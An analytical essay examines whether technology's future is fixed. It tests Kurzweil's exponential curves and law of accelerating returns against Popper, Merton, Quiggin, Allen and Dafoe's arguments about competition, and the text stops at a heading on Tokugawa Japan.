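# Is the Future of Technology Fixed? Kurzweil's Exponential Curves and the Case for Deliberate Construction

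## What "the future of technology is fixed" can mean

The question is whether the technologies of the coming decades are already settled, so that a careful observer could list and date them, or whether they depend on what people decide to build. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, holds that technology advances along exponential curves regular enough to predict when future technologies will arrive. The investor Peter Thiel argues that the future is open and that a technology nobody works on never gets built. Others say that competition among firms and states decides which technologies arrive, regardless of what any one of them prefers. *Technological determinism* usually refers to views that technology develops by its own logic, shapes society, or both.

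This disagreement is partly real and partly due to the word "inevitable", which covers several claims that can be true or false independently.

### Exponential growth and the straight line

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, as savings do at a fixed interest rate. The usual measure of the pace is the *doubling time*. A quantity that starts at N and doubles every T years reaches N × 2^(t/T) after t years. If it doubles every two years, it doubles ten times in twenty years and grows by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. Shortening the doubling time to 18 months allows thirteen and a third doublings in the same period, which makes the final quantity about ten times larger.

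| Doubling time | Growth per year | Gain in 20 years | Years to a tenfold gain | Years to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 41% | about 1,000-fold | 6.6 | 40 |
| 18 months | 59% | about 10,000-fold | 5.0 | 30 |
| 1 year | 100% | about 1,000,000-fold | 3.3 | 20 |

On an ordinary graph, an exponential curve looks flat for a long time and then shoots up. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent multiplication by equal amounts, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. An exponential trend then appears as a straight line whose slope shows its growth rate, and people may be tempted to extend the line and treat it as a forecast.

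Exponential forecasts are more sensitive to some errors than to others. If a task needs ten times the computing power that a forecaster assumed, the predicted date slips by less than seven years at a two-year doubling time. Errors in the growth rate are worse because they compound. If two trends start at 1 and have doubling times of 24 and 18 months, they reach 4 and about 6.3 after four years, a gap that patchy data could hide. After thirty years, the slower trend has reached about 33,000 and the faster one has passed a million.

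### Laws, trends and conditional forecasts

A straight line through past data may or may not support a forecast, depending on what kind of regularity underlies it. The philosopher Karl Popper examined this subject in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He used "historicism" to mean the belief that history necessarily develops toward a definite end.

In Popper's account, a law is universal. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* includes the example of a thread that can carry one pound. It breaks under two pounds, and so does every other thread of the same make. A trend describes a single stretch of history, such as a quantity rising at a certain rate over certain years. Popper accepted that trends exist and can be useful to know, but a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. For example, Marx had observed that the means of production tend to accumulate,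 and Popper remarked that one should hardly expect this to continue in a rapidly shrinking population.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* lists "technical progress" among Popper's own examples of trends that people mistake for laws. It also describes his distinction between a conditional prediction ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") and an unconditional prophecy ("Y will take place"). Natural science mostly makes conditional predictions. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally by combining conditional predictions with the knowledge that the conditions hold. They can know this because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, whereas modern society is neither.

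Anyone who extends a technological trend by thirty years also needs some reason to think that the money, engineers, customers and physical room for improvement will still be there. With those conditions stated, the extended line becomes a *conditional forecast*. Popper suggested finding these conditions by repeatedly trying to imagine circumstances in which the trend would disappear.

Popper also argued more broadly that nobody can predict history, because new knowledge shapes it and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. For technology, this rules out describing next decade's discovery now, since that would amount to making the discovery now, but it leaves room for forecasting a rate. A life insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, the cost of a calculation might fall at a steady pace even if every improvement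 behind the fall comes as a surprise. Some critics go further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudelson (1980) contends that Popper never showed laws of social development to be impossible. Even if Hudelson is right, a forecaster who has only a trend still has to explain what keeps it going.

### Three claims that share the word "inevitable"

Some outcomes are *fixed regardless of choice*, meaning they would happen whatever people did. The sun will set this evening. The heat from the plutonium that powers an old space probe will halve in about 88 years, and no engineer can slow the decay. Fatalism treats human affairs the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines it as the thesis that events are destined to occur "no matter what we do". The entry separates fatalism from determinism, on which events unfold according to natural laws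 and causes. People's choices can be among those causes, so they can make a difference to what happens. Hardly anyone is a fatalist about inventions once the claim is spelled out, because a machine doesn't design and assemble itself.

Other outcomes are *fixed through choice*. People can rely on finding bread in the shops tomorrow, although every baker is free not to bake. When the patent on a best-selling pill runs out, we can expect cheap copies because several firms each have good reason to make them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen read Marx in this way. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) quotes a footnote in which Cohen writes that the socialist revolution was inevitable, in so far as it was, "because of what men, being rational, are bound to do".

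This can work even if people don't see where they are heading. One of Cohen's examples is the merging of small workshops into factories, which guild rules had prohibited. Employers may have merged the workshops because they saw that large factories produced more efficiently, or they may have done so for all sorts of reasons, and the large factories then outlasted their smaller competitors. Efficiency explains the result either way. Such outcomes are only as firm as the reasons behind them. If a government caps the price of a loaf below the cost of the flour, for example, bakers will stop making bread.

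A third group of outcomes is *fixed in destination*, but their date and manner are open. In *de Fato* (1914 translation), written in 44 BC, the Roman statesman Cicero compares two statements about the general Scipio. "Scipio will die" cannot turn out false, because all men die. "Scipio will die at night, in bed, at an enemy's hand" may be just as true, but people can know it only once it has happened. A technological claim of the same form as the first is that any civilisation that keeps doing physics will sooner or later learn to release nuclear energy, though a war or a treaty might move the date by decades.

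The claim that a technology will eventually arrive is hard to refute because it sets no deadline. We know from biology that people die, but the usual reason for saying that a technology must come eventually is that, given enough time, somebody will choose to build it. The claim is therefore a prediction about people's choices. It may still be true, but to people who live through a thirty-year delay, the delay can matter more than the eventual arrival.

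### The idle argument

If an outcome is certain, why do anything about it? Cicero gives an old version of this thought, which Greek philosophers called the *argos logos*, or idle argument:

1. If fate has it that you will recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If fate has it that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
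3. Fate has settled it one way or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero notes that the argument can be made equally well without fate, by saying only that "you will recover" has been true, or false, from all eternity. Anyone who followed the argument would do nothing for the rest of their life.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, especially needed to answer the argument that fate makes action pointless, because the Stoics believed that everything happens by fate. His reply separates simple facts from compound ones. If it is a simple fact that Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to father Oedipus, nobody could add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", since fathering a child includes that. Similarly, Milo cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. Chrysippus called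 such events "confatal", meaning fated together, and counted recovery among them. If a patient is fated to recover by way of a doctor, then calling the doctor is fated too.

The first premise of the idle argument is mistaken. "You will recover" does not imply that you would have recovered without the doctor, because it describes only what will happen, not what would have happened in a different case. The words "whether or not" add this second claim without justification.

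Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy, objected that if prior causes bring about everything, including the call to the doctor, then nothing is in our power. He argued that some things plainly are in our power, so not everything happens by fate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chrysippus* describes a partial answer from Chrysippus. A push starts a cylinder moving, but the cylinder rolls because of its shape. Similarly, events prompt people to act, but they act from their own natures. Critics reply that people do not choose their natures either. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) still defends one ancient version of the idle argument as a good objection to the Stoics.

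Chrysippus seems to be right about the patient's question, whether the doctor makes a difference, which is narrower than Carneades' question of whether people are free. The patient's question is also the one that matters for technology. A forecaster may be justly confident that an industry will double its product's performance in two years, and that confidence may rest entirely on knowing that ten thousand engineers will come to work. If the engineers hear the forecast, conclude that the improvement is coming anyway and stop working, it won't happen. Opponents of a technology can be tempted by the idle argument too, when they reason that there is no point in resisting something that is bound to arrive. In both cases the outcome can be highly predictable and still depend wholly on what people do.

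The reply shows only that an action *can* matter to a predictable outcome, not that a given action does. A cold, for example, clears up with or without a doctor. To tell whether an action matters, one has to check in each case whether the same outcome would happen without it.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike planets, the engineers who go home have reacted to a prediction. The American sociologist Robert Merton (1948) drew this contrast in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* using Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict about its return. He illustrated the human case with the Last National Bank, an invented bank that is sound in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Like any bank, it cannot repay all its depositors at once, so each depositor who hears the rumour has reason to withdraw their money before the others do. The growing queues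 bring more people, and within days the bank fails, making the false rumour true.

By Merton's definition, a *self-fulfilling prophecy* must be false at first and provoke the behaviour that makes it true. In a footnote, Merton mentions the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that it fails. For example, a radio warning of a traffic jam can send enough drivers onto other roads to keep the first one clear. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists several later names for Merton's idea, including Popper's "Oedipus effect". In the legend, Laius abandons the infant Oedipus because an oracle says his son will kill him, and Oedipus does so because the two later meet as strangers.

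A forecast about technology can have this power without starting out false, as long as several futures are possible and the forecast leads people toward one of them, for example by persuading investors to fund the work it predicts. Some observers describe Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, in this way.

This makes a good record of prediction harder to interpret. Merton observed that the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along. The prediction that the Last National Bank would fail came true because people repeated it in the queue, and it would have been wrong if someone had written it on a slip of paper and locked it in a drawer. A published forecast may therefore succeed because the forecaster saw where things were going or because the forecast influenced where they went, and its accuracy alone cannot show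 which.

### Whose choice?

A depositor in Merton's story who stayed calm and left their money in the bank would have lost it, and the bank would still have failed. For any one depositor, the collapse was fixed. The government, however, could change the conditions that led to runs. By Merton's figures, an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and the average was 2,276 in the years around the 1929 crash. Then Congress set up federal deposit insurance and passed other banking laws, and over the next twelve years the average was 28. Many of the weakest banks had already gone by then, so the laws may not explain the whole drop. Still, without relying on depositors' courage, the insurance gave them much less reason to run.

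Whether a technology can be stopped also depends on who is trying to stop it. An engineer who thinks a new weapon should not exist can resign, but the employer will probably hire a replacement. If the firm drops the project, a rival may take the contract. A state can forbid the work within its borders while its neighbour carries on. At each level, someone can truthfully say that the weapon is coming "whatever we do", but the statement may be false one level up, where "we" refers to a larger group. Humanity as a whole could leave the weapon unbuilt, since there is nobody else to build it. But no single body makes decisions for humanity, so what it can do in practice depends on the agreements that states can reach and verify.

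## Kurzweil's case for exponential progress

Kurzweil started studying trends because he was an inventor and had to time his products. An invention takes years to finish, and by then prices, components and customers have changed. In *The Singularity*, a talk that the website Edge published around 2001, he compares timing an invention to catching a wave when surfing. Inventors mostly fail, he says, because the market isn't ready for a device that works. He built mathematical models to help with the timing, and later used them to make projections decades ahead.

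Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, blames most bad long-range forecasts on an "intuitive linear" view, which assumes that today's pace of change will continue. For example, a Nobel laureate had dismissed fears of self-replicating nanomachines on the grounds that such machines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years at the 2001 pace, but he holds that the pace doubles every decade. By his calculation, the first ten years bring 20 years' worth of progress, the next ten bring 40, and five more bring another 40, so a hundred years' worth of progress takes only 25 years. This method applies the pace reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. Treating the acceleration as continuous gives about 30 years instead. Kurzweil's method, applied to a full century, gives his well-known figure of 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first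 century.

### Better tools, more money and new paradigms

The *law of accelerating returns* is Kurzweil's claim that technological progress speeds up exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. The first computer designers drew their machines with pen and paper. By 2001, software let designers lay out a complex system in a couple of days. Faster computers make better design tools possible, and those tools help engineers build faster computers. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into improving it, which Kurzweil expects to raise the growth rate itself.

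Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and applies his law of accelerating returns to both. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the major changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. The milestones are the loosest part of his case, because somebody has to choose which events count, and recent events are easier to recall and to divide into separate milestones. In his *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), addressed to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil rejects an attempt to extend his milestone chart into the future, which he says shows only that acceleration has occurred. He bases his predicted dates on measured quantities such as computing per dollar.

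Kurzweil says that each technique, which he calls a *paradigm*, follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off near its limit. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer make them smaller and keep the vacuum, then turned to transistors, which work differently. Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. Kurzweil expected the law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

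In an essay at Edge, Kurzweil argues that a successor should arrive on time because the pressure to find a new paradigm grows as the limits of the old one become apparent. That explains why people would search for a successor, but it can't guarantee that one exists. The reply to Kelly acknowledges this. Even on the right kind of chart, a forecaster may extend the line only after making sure that new paradigms are available and will not saturate. By Popper's standard, this is a conditional forecast with one of its conditions stated. The evidence that the condition will hold is four past successions and a list of candidates in laboratories.

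### Forty-nine machines

The main evidence in the 2001 essay is a plot of 49 well-known twentieth-century calculators and computers. For each, Kurzweil works out how many calculations per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. He prefers this measure to transistor counts because it captures every kind of improvement, including better circuit design and use of memory.

On a logarithmic scale, Kurzweil's points bend upward instead of following a straight line. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the end of the century. He fits the points with this formula:

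log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000, from the formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | about 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | about 10^26 | 8 months |

The growth in the plot continued through a century that included two world wars and the Great Depression. Choosing famous machines exaggerates the trend a little, because disappointing computers seldom become famous, but this selection could hardly produce a gain of fourteen orders of magnitude.

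Kurzweil's claim that the doubling time keeps shrinking is less secure than his claim that growth is exponential. In a review of his *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) for *The Spectator*, Honigmann says a dollar bought about 12 million computations per second in 2005 and 48 billion at the time of writing. That 4,000-fold gain is twelve doublings in just under two decades, or one every year and a half and a little more. Growth stayed exponential, but the doubling time stopped shrinking, so the gain fell far short of the nearly 500,000-fold that the 2001 formula implies for the same years.

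### The model behind the curve

Kurzweil also offers a small mathematical model to explain why growth should be exponential at all. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. He makes two assumptions:

1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = aW.
2. Knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power: dW/dt = bV.

Here a and b are constants, and dW/dt is the yearly growth in knowledge. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W(t) = W(0) × e^(abt), and V grows at the same exponential rate. The doubling time is 0.69/(ab). If ab is 0.35 per year, computing power doubles about every two years.

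To get the upward bend, Kurzweil adds spending on computation, N, and assumes that it too grows exponentially, at some rate g. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to the total amount of computing in use, so dW/dt = bNV = abNW. The growth rate of W is abN, which rises as fast as spending does. If spending doubles every decade, a doubling time of two years shrinks to one year after ten years and to six months after twenty. The full solution is

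W(t) = W(0) × exp[(abN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)],

where N₀ is the initial spending. This is a double exponential, an exponential inside another exponential. (The formula printed in the essay is a slip. It simplifies to an exponent in t², which describes a growth rate that rises by equal amounts each year. The equations themselves and the formula fitted to the 49 machines do give double exponentials.)

The exponential result depends almost entirely on the second assumption, that a given amount of computing adds the same amount of knowledge however much people already know. This is false if early discoveries are easier than later ones. If the rate at which knowledge grows is proportional to the square root of W, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and the line on the logarithmic plot flattens. If the rate is proportional to W², each doubling takes half as long as the last,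 and W reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth is steadily exponential only if the rate is strictly proportional to W. Kurzweil argues that the first assumption is conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects, but he gives no comparable argument for the second.

A straight line can also arise in a way that Kurzweil doesn't discuss. Under the square-root rule, if spending grows at 10% a year, knowledge ends up growing exponentially at about 20% a year. The tools don't sustain this growth by themselves, so the curve starts to flatten once spending levels off. A plot of computing per dollar looks the same in both cases, so it can't show whether progress sustains itself or people keep paying more for it. Human decisions enter the model implicitly, through b and N, and the model takes the growth of N as given.

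### From cheap computing to 2029 and 2045

To turn computing per dollar into a date for human-level AI, Kurzweil needs an estimate of how much computing a brain does. The 2001 essay multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. On the fitted curve, $1,000 buys that much computing around 2023, and enough for ten billion brains, his round figure for the human race, around 2049. By 2006 he was working with estimates of 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second for one brain and using the top of the range.

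Kurzweil has always said that hardware alone is not enough for human-level AI. He planned to get the software mainly by reverse-engineering the brain, using scanners whose resolution improves exponentially. In 2001 he called it conservative to expect a complete map of the brain and working models of its regions within 30 years, and in 2006 he expected to have the brain's principles of operation within about twenty. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected both hardware and software to be in place by the end of the 2020s, hence his 2029 date for human-level AI. The chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that an AI will then do "everything that any human being can do".

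Kurzweil places the Singularity later, in 2045. Earlier writers had generally used the word for the arrival of machines more intelligent than humans, as the LessWrong post *review of kurzweil the singularity is near* points out. Kurzweil means a period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, chiefly because people merge with their machines. In his 2005 book, he projects that by the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, as much as all human brains together. The world spends about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000, so by his arithmetic the machine intelligence built in a single year would be a billion times greater than all human intelligence today. He chose 2045 because he thinks computing power will be high enough by then to transform everything, though the curve has no break or infinite point there.

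He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and The New Republic's *The Prophet* quotes the book's statement that humanity's long march to the Singularity "has become a sprint". In September 2026 the Hungarian news site ma.hu reported, in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, that he still stood by his 2029 forecast and expected human intelligence to grow as much as a million-fold by 2045. He had earlier predicted a billion-fold gain for the same date, in a statement that *Machines of Loving Grace* also quotes.

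Kurzweil's estimates of the computing power needed for human-level AI have changed more than his predicted dates. According to *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026), he reasoned in 1999 that human-level AI would come with machines capable of a trillion operations per second, and he predicted this for 2029. A trillion is one twenty-thousandth of the brain estimate in his 2001 essay, a gap that would take fourteen years to close at one doubling a year. The 2029 date therefore can't follow from the hardware curve alone. It must also depend heavily on Kurzweil's judgement about software, for which he has no comparable plot.

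### What stopping would take

Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, described Moore's law as just "a set of industry expectations and goals", which suggests that people chose the curve and might choose a different one. Kurzweil answers that the growth in computing per dollar goes back to the electromechanical machines of the 1890 American census, long before there was a chip industry to set goals. This is a fair reply to the claim that the industry's targets explain the whole century of growth, but it doesn't show that the targets had no effect on the pace once the industry existed.

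Kurzweil's explanation for exponential progress is economic. At his own speech-recognition company, each slightly more intelligent version sold better than the last. The company could sell the previous version for perhaps a quarter of the price of the current one, and couldn't give away the one before that. Three surviving competitors stayed close in quality, and others that fell behind, such as Speech Systems, went out of business. Kurzweil thinks the whole economy works like this. Thousands of firms each bring out the next version of a product, and every step makes sense by itself, so a superhuman machine can result without anyone setting out to build one.

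In the Edge talk, Kurzweil says that ethical debates are "like stones in a stream" and that the water runs around them. He argues that if a company such as Sun Microsystems stopped making more powerful computers because it was worried about the implications, it would soon have no business. Sun was a pointed example because its co-founder Bill Joy had argued in *Wired* in 2000 that people should give up some lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as too dangerous, a policy known as relinquishment.

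Kurzweil's answer to Joy depends on how much technology people would give up. He considers abandoning all technology neither desirable nor feasible. Abandoning a broad field such as nanotechnology would fail, he argues, because many separate projects feed into it, and a ban would drive the work underground, leaving the expertise with the least responsible people. He adds that it would be wrong to tell millions of cancer patients that researchers have cancelled their treatments because terrorists might misuse the same knowledge. He does support narrow relinquishment, and endorses a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which nanotechnologists agree not to develop machines that can replicate themselves in the natural environment.

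Kurzweil says that to stop progress toward intelligent machines, "We would have to repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition". He means this as proof that it can't be stopped, but the claim is conditional, since it implies that progress would end if competition did. He also says that his predictions aren't based on destiny and that the main force driving technology is economic.

So despite his talk of inevitability, he isn't a fatalist about technology. He holds that the broad capabilities, and roughly their dates, are *fixed through choice*, because buyers, engineers and investors can be relied on to choose what produces them. This is a stronger claim than that they are fixed in destination, because it commits him to a timetable. He is much less determinist about what people do with the capabilities, and writes that the story of the twenty-first century "has not yet been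 written". His support for the Foresight guideline is less determinist still, since it assumes that a profession can keep a feasible machine from being built. He doesn't say why competition would defeat a ban on nanotechnology but not this one, though presumably it is because a machine that replicates out of control is hard to sell.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued, as Popper had about historical trends, that Kurzweil's law is not a physical law and may stop holding. Their main objection, though, was about software.

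AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three possible routes to that software: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating it without fully understanding it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045.

They objected to the first route with what they called the *complexity brake*. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step gets harder. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their remark that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more neural variation they find. Passages collected in *Existential risk from AI* add that big conceptual breakthroughs don't arrive on schedule, and that neuroscience, fusion and cancer research have never advanced like Moore's law. The complexity brake contradicts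 the second assumption of Kurzweil's model, that knowledge always accumulates in proportion to computing power.

Duplicating a system also requires knowing how its parts work together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes the example of a bird, whose flight couldn't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, which discusses software at length. His usual answer to arguments from the brain's complexity is that its design must be fairly simple, because the genome contains it. The genome is highly repetitive, and he estimated its compressed size at 23 million bytes in 2001 and at 30 to 100 million in 2006. The wiring of an adult brain holds vastly more information, but he argues that the brain builds this up through growth and experience from a compact set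 of rules.

Allen and Greaves have the stronger argument about understanding the brain. The genome limits how much inherited information there is to discover, but its size is a poor guide to how long the discovery will take. A short computer program can behave in ways that take years to understand. A genome also needs a living cell and a developing body to produce a brain, and the byte count includes neither.

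That turned out not to matter much for AI. Today's language models come by the third route, because engineers train neural networks on enormous amounts of text without first working out how the brain thinks. Allen and Greaves had judged this route unlikely too, because AI research seemed so far from the goal. AI Impacts commented that they gave too little evidence for such judgements. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who by September 2026 didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. Aaronson thinks the Singularity "has already started; it's just wildly unevenly distributed".

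This favours Kurzweil's timetable over that of his critics, but it supports his reasoning less, because he had called copying the brain the most compelling way to get the software. The 2001 essay also describes neural networks that would learn by reading the world's books and journals, and that passage has proved far more accurate than the ones about scanning.

### Engineers and molecules

Kurzweil answered the objection that his law is not a physical law by comparing technological progress to a gas. Each molecule moves at random, so nobody can predict where a particular one will be, but physicists can predict the pressure and temperature of the whole gas very precisely. He argued that computing per dollar likewise follows a smooth path overall, even though each project and inventor is unpredictable. In his 2001 essay, he had already remarked how strange it is that so much human drama produces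 such regular curves.

The comparison does explain why one engineer's resignation or one company's bankruptcy barely affects the overall result. If ten thousand projects succeed or fail independently, their average result varies only one hundredth as much as the result of a single project.

But averaging works for molecules because they are nearly independent, whereas engineers share customers, lenders, governments and fashions. Suppose the results of any two projects have a correlation of just 0.1, because all projects suffer when interest rates rise or a war cuts off supplies. The average of a large number of projects then varies about a third as much as a single project does, and adding more hardly reduces the variation, because shocks that affect every project don't cancel out.

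Unlike the molecules in a gas, people can also read forecasts and act on them. Kurzweil's essay opens by jokingly promising "you" $40 trillion, where "you" means everyone. The stock market was worth about $20 trillion, and he reasons that prices would triple if all investors adopted the exponential view. Even if that valuation is wrong, the forecast could help to fulfil itself, because higher share prices would make it cheaper for technology firms to raise money, and some of that money would fund the progress he predicts. People, unlike molecules, can also coordinate, for example by adopting the Foresight guideline.

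A real gas behaves predictably as a whole, but people can still change its behavior. The pressure in a cylinder depends on its temperature and volume, so anyone who can cool the cylinder can lower the pressure without knowing where a single molecule is. If progress in computing resembles a gas, governments and large funders may be able to change its course by changing the conditions in which everybody works. Kurzweil's analogy is good evidence that a lone engineer can't change that course, but it isn't evidence that those who set the conditions can't.

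### Cheap computing and the rest of the economy

In *Singularity draft review* (2005), written for the blog Crooked Timber, the Australian economist John Quiggin saw no sign that computing was slowing down but questioned what would follow from its progress. He found Kurzweil's claims about biotechnology and nanotechnology unconvincing, and thought progress outside computing and communications had slowed to a crawl. As an example, he noted that his copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as a steamship would have needed in his great-grandfather's day.

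Quiggin pointed out that a thousand-fold gain in computing over twenty years could have either of two results. Computers might do mostly what they do already at almost no cost, while the rest of the economy carries on as before. Or digital methods might take over one activity after another, so that each begins to improve at the pace of computing. This happened to communications around 1990, when its rate of technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent. If it happened to much of the economy, even a few years of such growth would upset most economic calculations.

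The outcome depends on the *elasticity of demand* for computation, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity is exactly one, the extra use offsets the lower price and total spending stays the same. When the price falls a thousand-fold, an elasticity of 1.2 makes total spending rise about fourfold, and an elasticity of 0.8 makes it shrink to about a quarter. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because only a value very close to one keeps economic growth on its familiar path of around 3 per cent. In 2005 he thought the true value was a bit above one. It might stay near one because many problems may come to resemble weather forecasting, where each equal improvement takes a multiple of the previous computing power.

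Kurzweil argued in 2001 that official statistics understate progress because they miss much of the improvement in what a dollar buys. The estimate he cites would add about one percentage point to annual growth, a significant correction but far too small to settle the matter in his favour.

Quiggin (2026) republished the review that October in *The Singularity has been postponed* because he found it had anticipated the current debate about AI and growth. He posted it again in November with a new preface. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) expects AI to take over the economy if superintelligent agents become real. Otherwise, AI may transform fields such as coding and mathematics while leaving many others largely unchanged, and investors would then lose most of the money they have put into giant data centres. He finds the second outcome a bit more plausible but says no one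 can be sure.

His elasticity matters for the curve as well as for the economy, because Kurzweil's model needs spending on computation to keep growing exponentially, and in the long run that money has to come from customers. Each fall in price brings in more revenue to fund the next only if the elasticity is above one. Below one, revenue falls with price, and the second loop in the law of accelerating returns reverses, so that progress reduces the money available for further progress.

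## The case that competition makes technologies inevitable

The argument from competition holds that the future is fixed even without the regular, decades-long curve that Kurzweil's forecasts need. If a technology gives its users an advantage, their rivals have to adopt it or fall behind, so it spreads even if progress is uneven and most people would rather do without it. Supporters can't use this argument to predict dates, but they use it to determine which technologies will arrive and, in the bolder versions, roughly in what order.

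### Technology as a force of its own

From the 1960s to the 1980s, several critics of technology wrote as if it had a will. Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described them in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. The French thinker Jacques Ellul wrote about *la technique*, roughly the takeover of life by whatever works best. In his account, people still make choices, but they do so under pressure and end up with what *la technique* requires. The American political theorist Langdon Winner described technology as autonomous.

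Later historians and sociologists objected that "technology" in this sense is an abstraction that cannot make decisions. When they studied how inventions developed, they found people with interests and ideologies arguing over what to build. This school, known as *social constructivism*, examined dead ends and rival designs, and concluded that even the bicycle could have ended up looking different. "Technological determinism" became a term critics used for other people's views. Dafoe started a doctorate at Cornell hoping to explain long-run trends in technology, and his department told him that nobody serious believed in technological determinism.

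The constructivists were right that every invention requires somebody to decide something, but separate decisions can add up to a pattern nobody wanted. Dafoe mentions the agricultural revolution, which seems to have left the median person in worse health for thousands of years. The spread of farming would be hard to understand if history were the sum of what people try to achieve. It makes more sense if farming peoples grew numerous enough to displace foragers who lived better.

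### Adopt or lose

In 2015, Dafoe published a theory he calls *military–economic adaptationism*. An old objection to determinism is that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology at first. But once one group becomes richer or stronger by using it, the others have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

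Dafoe pictures this as several layers of selection. Psychology and culture decide what people try locally. To last and spread, a way of life needs resources, so it also has to survive economic competition, and sooner or later a neighbour tests it by force. He puts the environment above these layers, because a society can beat all its rivals and still exhaust the land it lives on. Each layer leaves some freedom to the ones below. Britain, for example, kept small local power stations for a long time, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited its ideas about local democracy. It moved to a national grid once the extra cost became excessive under the pressure of war.

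The pressure builds faster when the technology gives a larger advantage. Suppose countries with 1% of the world's resources adopt a technology and then grow 1% a year faster than everyone else. They need about 460 years to match the rest of the world combined. If they grow 5% faster, they need 94 years, and at 20% they need 25. Conquest and imitation can shorten these times. But if the rest of the world imposes penalties that cost the adopters more than the technology earns them, their share shrinks. Competition therefore favours a technology only if it is profitable under the existing rules, and people can sometimes change those rules.

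Dafoe also has an explanation for why scholars keep disagreeing. He found that the closer their methods bring them to individual people, the more likely they are to conclude that choices and ideas matter most. Those who study centuries and continents tend toward determinism. He compares them with scientists studying water. Some see that wind makes ripples, others see that stones make waves, and a lone observer who has travelled the world reports that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to dismiss this report merely because nobody yet knows how the Moon could pull on the sea. The observer still owes them a mechanism, and for history Dafoe offers competition.

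The comparison is a fair defence of looking for large patterns, but the evidence for the tides is much better, because anyone on a coast can check them daily, whereas human history has happened only once. A survey of thousands of years also mainly shows the societies that won, and makes a delay of two centuries hard to notice.

Wars are also rare in the daily records that constructivists read. Dafoe answers that people act in anticipation of competition. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing it and building another, and governments likewise reform because they imagine losing. This is surely true of many reforms, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a historian could attribute the same reform to an ideology of national greatness. Dafoe acknowledges the difficulty, and looked for a society that had openly resisted competitive pressure.

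### Tokugawa Japan

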